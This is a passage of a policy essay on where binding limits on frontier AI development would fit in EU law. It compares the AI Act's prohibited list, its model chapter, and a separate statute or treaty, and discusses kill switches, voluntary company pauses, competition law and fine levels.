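Some US lawmakers want developers to build a "kill switch" for suspending or shutting down their models when severe risks arise, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Such a switch would make any pause easier to carry out, but someone would still need the authority to decide when to use it. The bills to ban superintelligence are far stricter, and none has passed.

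### Companies that stopped on their own

No regulator has stopped a frontier training run, but companies have paused some of their own training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in some of its training and a hold on its largest planned run until 28 August. After another incident in September, the company said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a pause of several weeks in some of its riskier training environments.

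These pauses show that stopping is technically possible. But the companies chose when to stop, what to include and when to resume, and nobody else could enforce their decisions, so the pauses aren't law. Companies can also withdraw a promise to pause. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

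Law can make developers' promises more binding. California's SB 53 lets the state attorney general seek a fine of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own published framework. But the developer writes the framework and may amend it, so it can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less.

Companies cannot easily stop frontier development by agreeing to stop together. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in September 2026, and the heads of several rival laboratories backed the idea. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the Commission, then offered to bring the leading laboratories together to discuss it. But EU competition law bans companies from making agreements that restrict competition, and Article 101 TFEU lists limits on "technical development" among its examples. Companies could ask for an exemption on the ground that a joint pause benefits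 the public, but a law requiring the pause would be legally safer.

### Where each draft would fit

The three draft rules have different requirements, so the best place in the law may differ for each. No legislature has adopted any of them, so these are judgements about how each would work.

| | Prohibited list | Model chapter | Separate statute or treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: compute cap | Possible only with major changes, and the number would be hard to update | The chapter already counts compute, but legislators would have to turn a reporting line into a ceiling | Best, because a treaty could bind developers outside the EU and defence ministries |
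| B: capability ban | Best for supply and use | Could require tests and safeguards before release | Useful for criminal penalties against people who intend to build such a system |
| C: conditional pause | Poor, because permission would be part of the rule | Best, because companies already assess and report these risks | Needed if several countries want to share the decision |

Moving draft C to the model chapter would change who decides whether the risks are acceptable. Signatories of the safety code already promise not to proceed if the risks are unacceptable. Legislators could make this a duty for every provider of a model with systemic risk and have the AI Office judge the risk at fixed points in training. They would still have to amend the exclusion for development before release, and the Office would need more testers. It has around 125 staff, while the experts who chaired the work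 on the code wanted 200 to implement the whole Act.

The cap could use the chapter's method of counting compute, and the Commission can already update the 10^25 threshold by delegated act. But updating it only changes which models have extra duties. Parliament and the Council would have to pass a new law to turn any threshold into a limit. That law would have the same internal market problem as a cap in Article 5, and it would not bind an American developer who trains at home and sells elsewhere.

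A separate statute gives drafters the most freedom. They can define "training" without rewriting the rest of the AI Act, include criminal penalties, and apply the rule to the government, as the British superintelligence bill does. Weapons treaties show that states can ban development across borders. But drafters have to create new definitions, an authority and inspection powers, and a treaty binds only the countries that join. An EU member state acting alone would also have to show that the AI Act leaves room for a national limit.

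### The case for using the list anyway

Supporters of red lines want rules that nobody can negotiate around, and Article 5 is the nearest model in EU law. A ban is clearer than a duty to "assess and mitigate", especially for the compute cap, since a company can calculate its FLOP. The advantage is smaller for the other drafts. For example, a ban on self-copying is about as hard to interpret as Article 55 once drafters add safeguards, tests and a standard for what a developer "should know".

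The Article 5 list also carries the highest fines. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that the maximum under the model chapter is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Both figures are less than half of those for Article 5. But legislators could raise the model chapter's fine in the same bill that adds the limit, so the difference is a weak reason to put the limit in Article 5 instead.

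The strongest argument for using Article 5 is that it leaves companies less room to weigh risks against benefits. If fundamental rights are boundaries, as Yeung and Bygrave argue, they mean little when each company decides whether crossing them is worthwhile. Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Soares that even staff at AI laboratories feel powerless to control the pace of change. If he is right, a rule that relies on a company's own finding of "acceptable" risk leaves the decision to the wrong party. But an external authority can make that decision under the model chapter too. An unconditional ban is needed only if no safeguards could be enough.

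### The case against using it

The people who wrote and run the Act mostly want to use the existing law. A Commission spokesperson said in response to Amodei's proposal that the EU had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards. Benifei is less satisfied, but he told Soares that he wanted clearer rules, enforcement and dissuasive fines rather than a ban on research, even though he had signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines.

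A practical reason to avoid putting a cap in Article 5 is that it would be slow to update. Legislators would need to pass a new law each time the cap went out of date, unless they let the Commission change the number, as it can with the 10^25 threshold. An executive body could then widen or narrow a ban, a power that Parliament and the Council have so far kept for themselves.

Article 5 is also written for products and their uses, and adding training to it could weaken the existing bans. The rules on police facial recognition already fit poorly on the list, as Wendehorst noted, and draft C would add another ban that an authority can lift for some of the world's richest companies. An employer that wants to read workers' emotions could then ask why it can't apply for permission too.

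Adding a frontier limit also carries a political risk, because legislators would have to reopen the article, and governments that dislike its limits on policing could ask for wider exceptions in return. This isn't inevitable, since the 2026 amendment didn't remove any of the original eight bans. But that amendment banned apps that undress people, which almost nobody in Parliament wanted to defend. A limit on frontier development would face opposition from governments that want their own AI laboratories, so its supporters would have to concede more.
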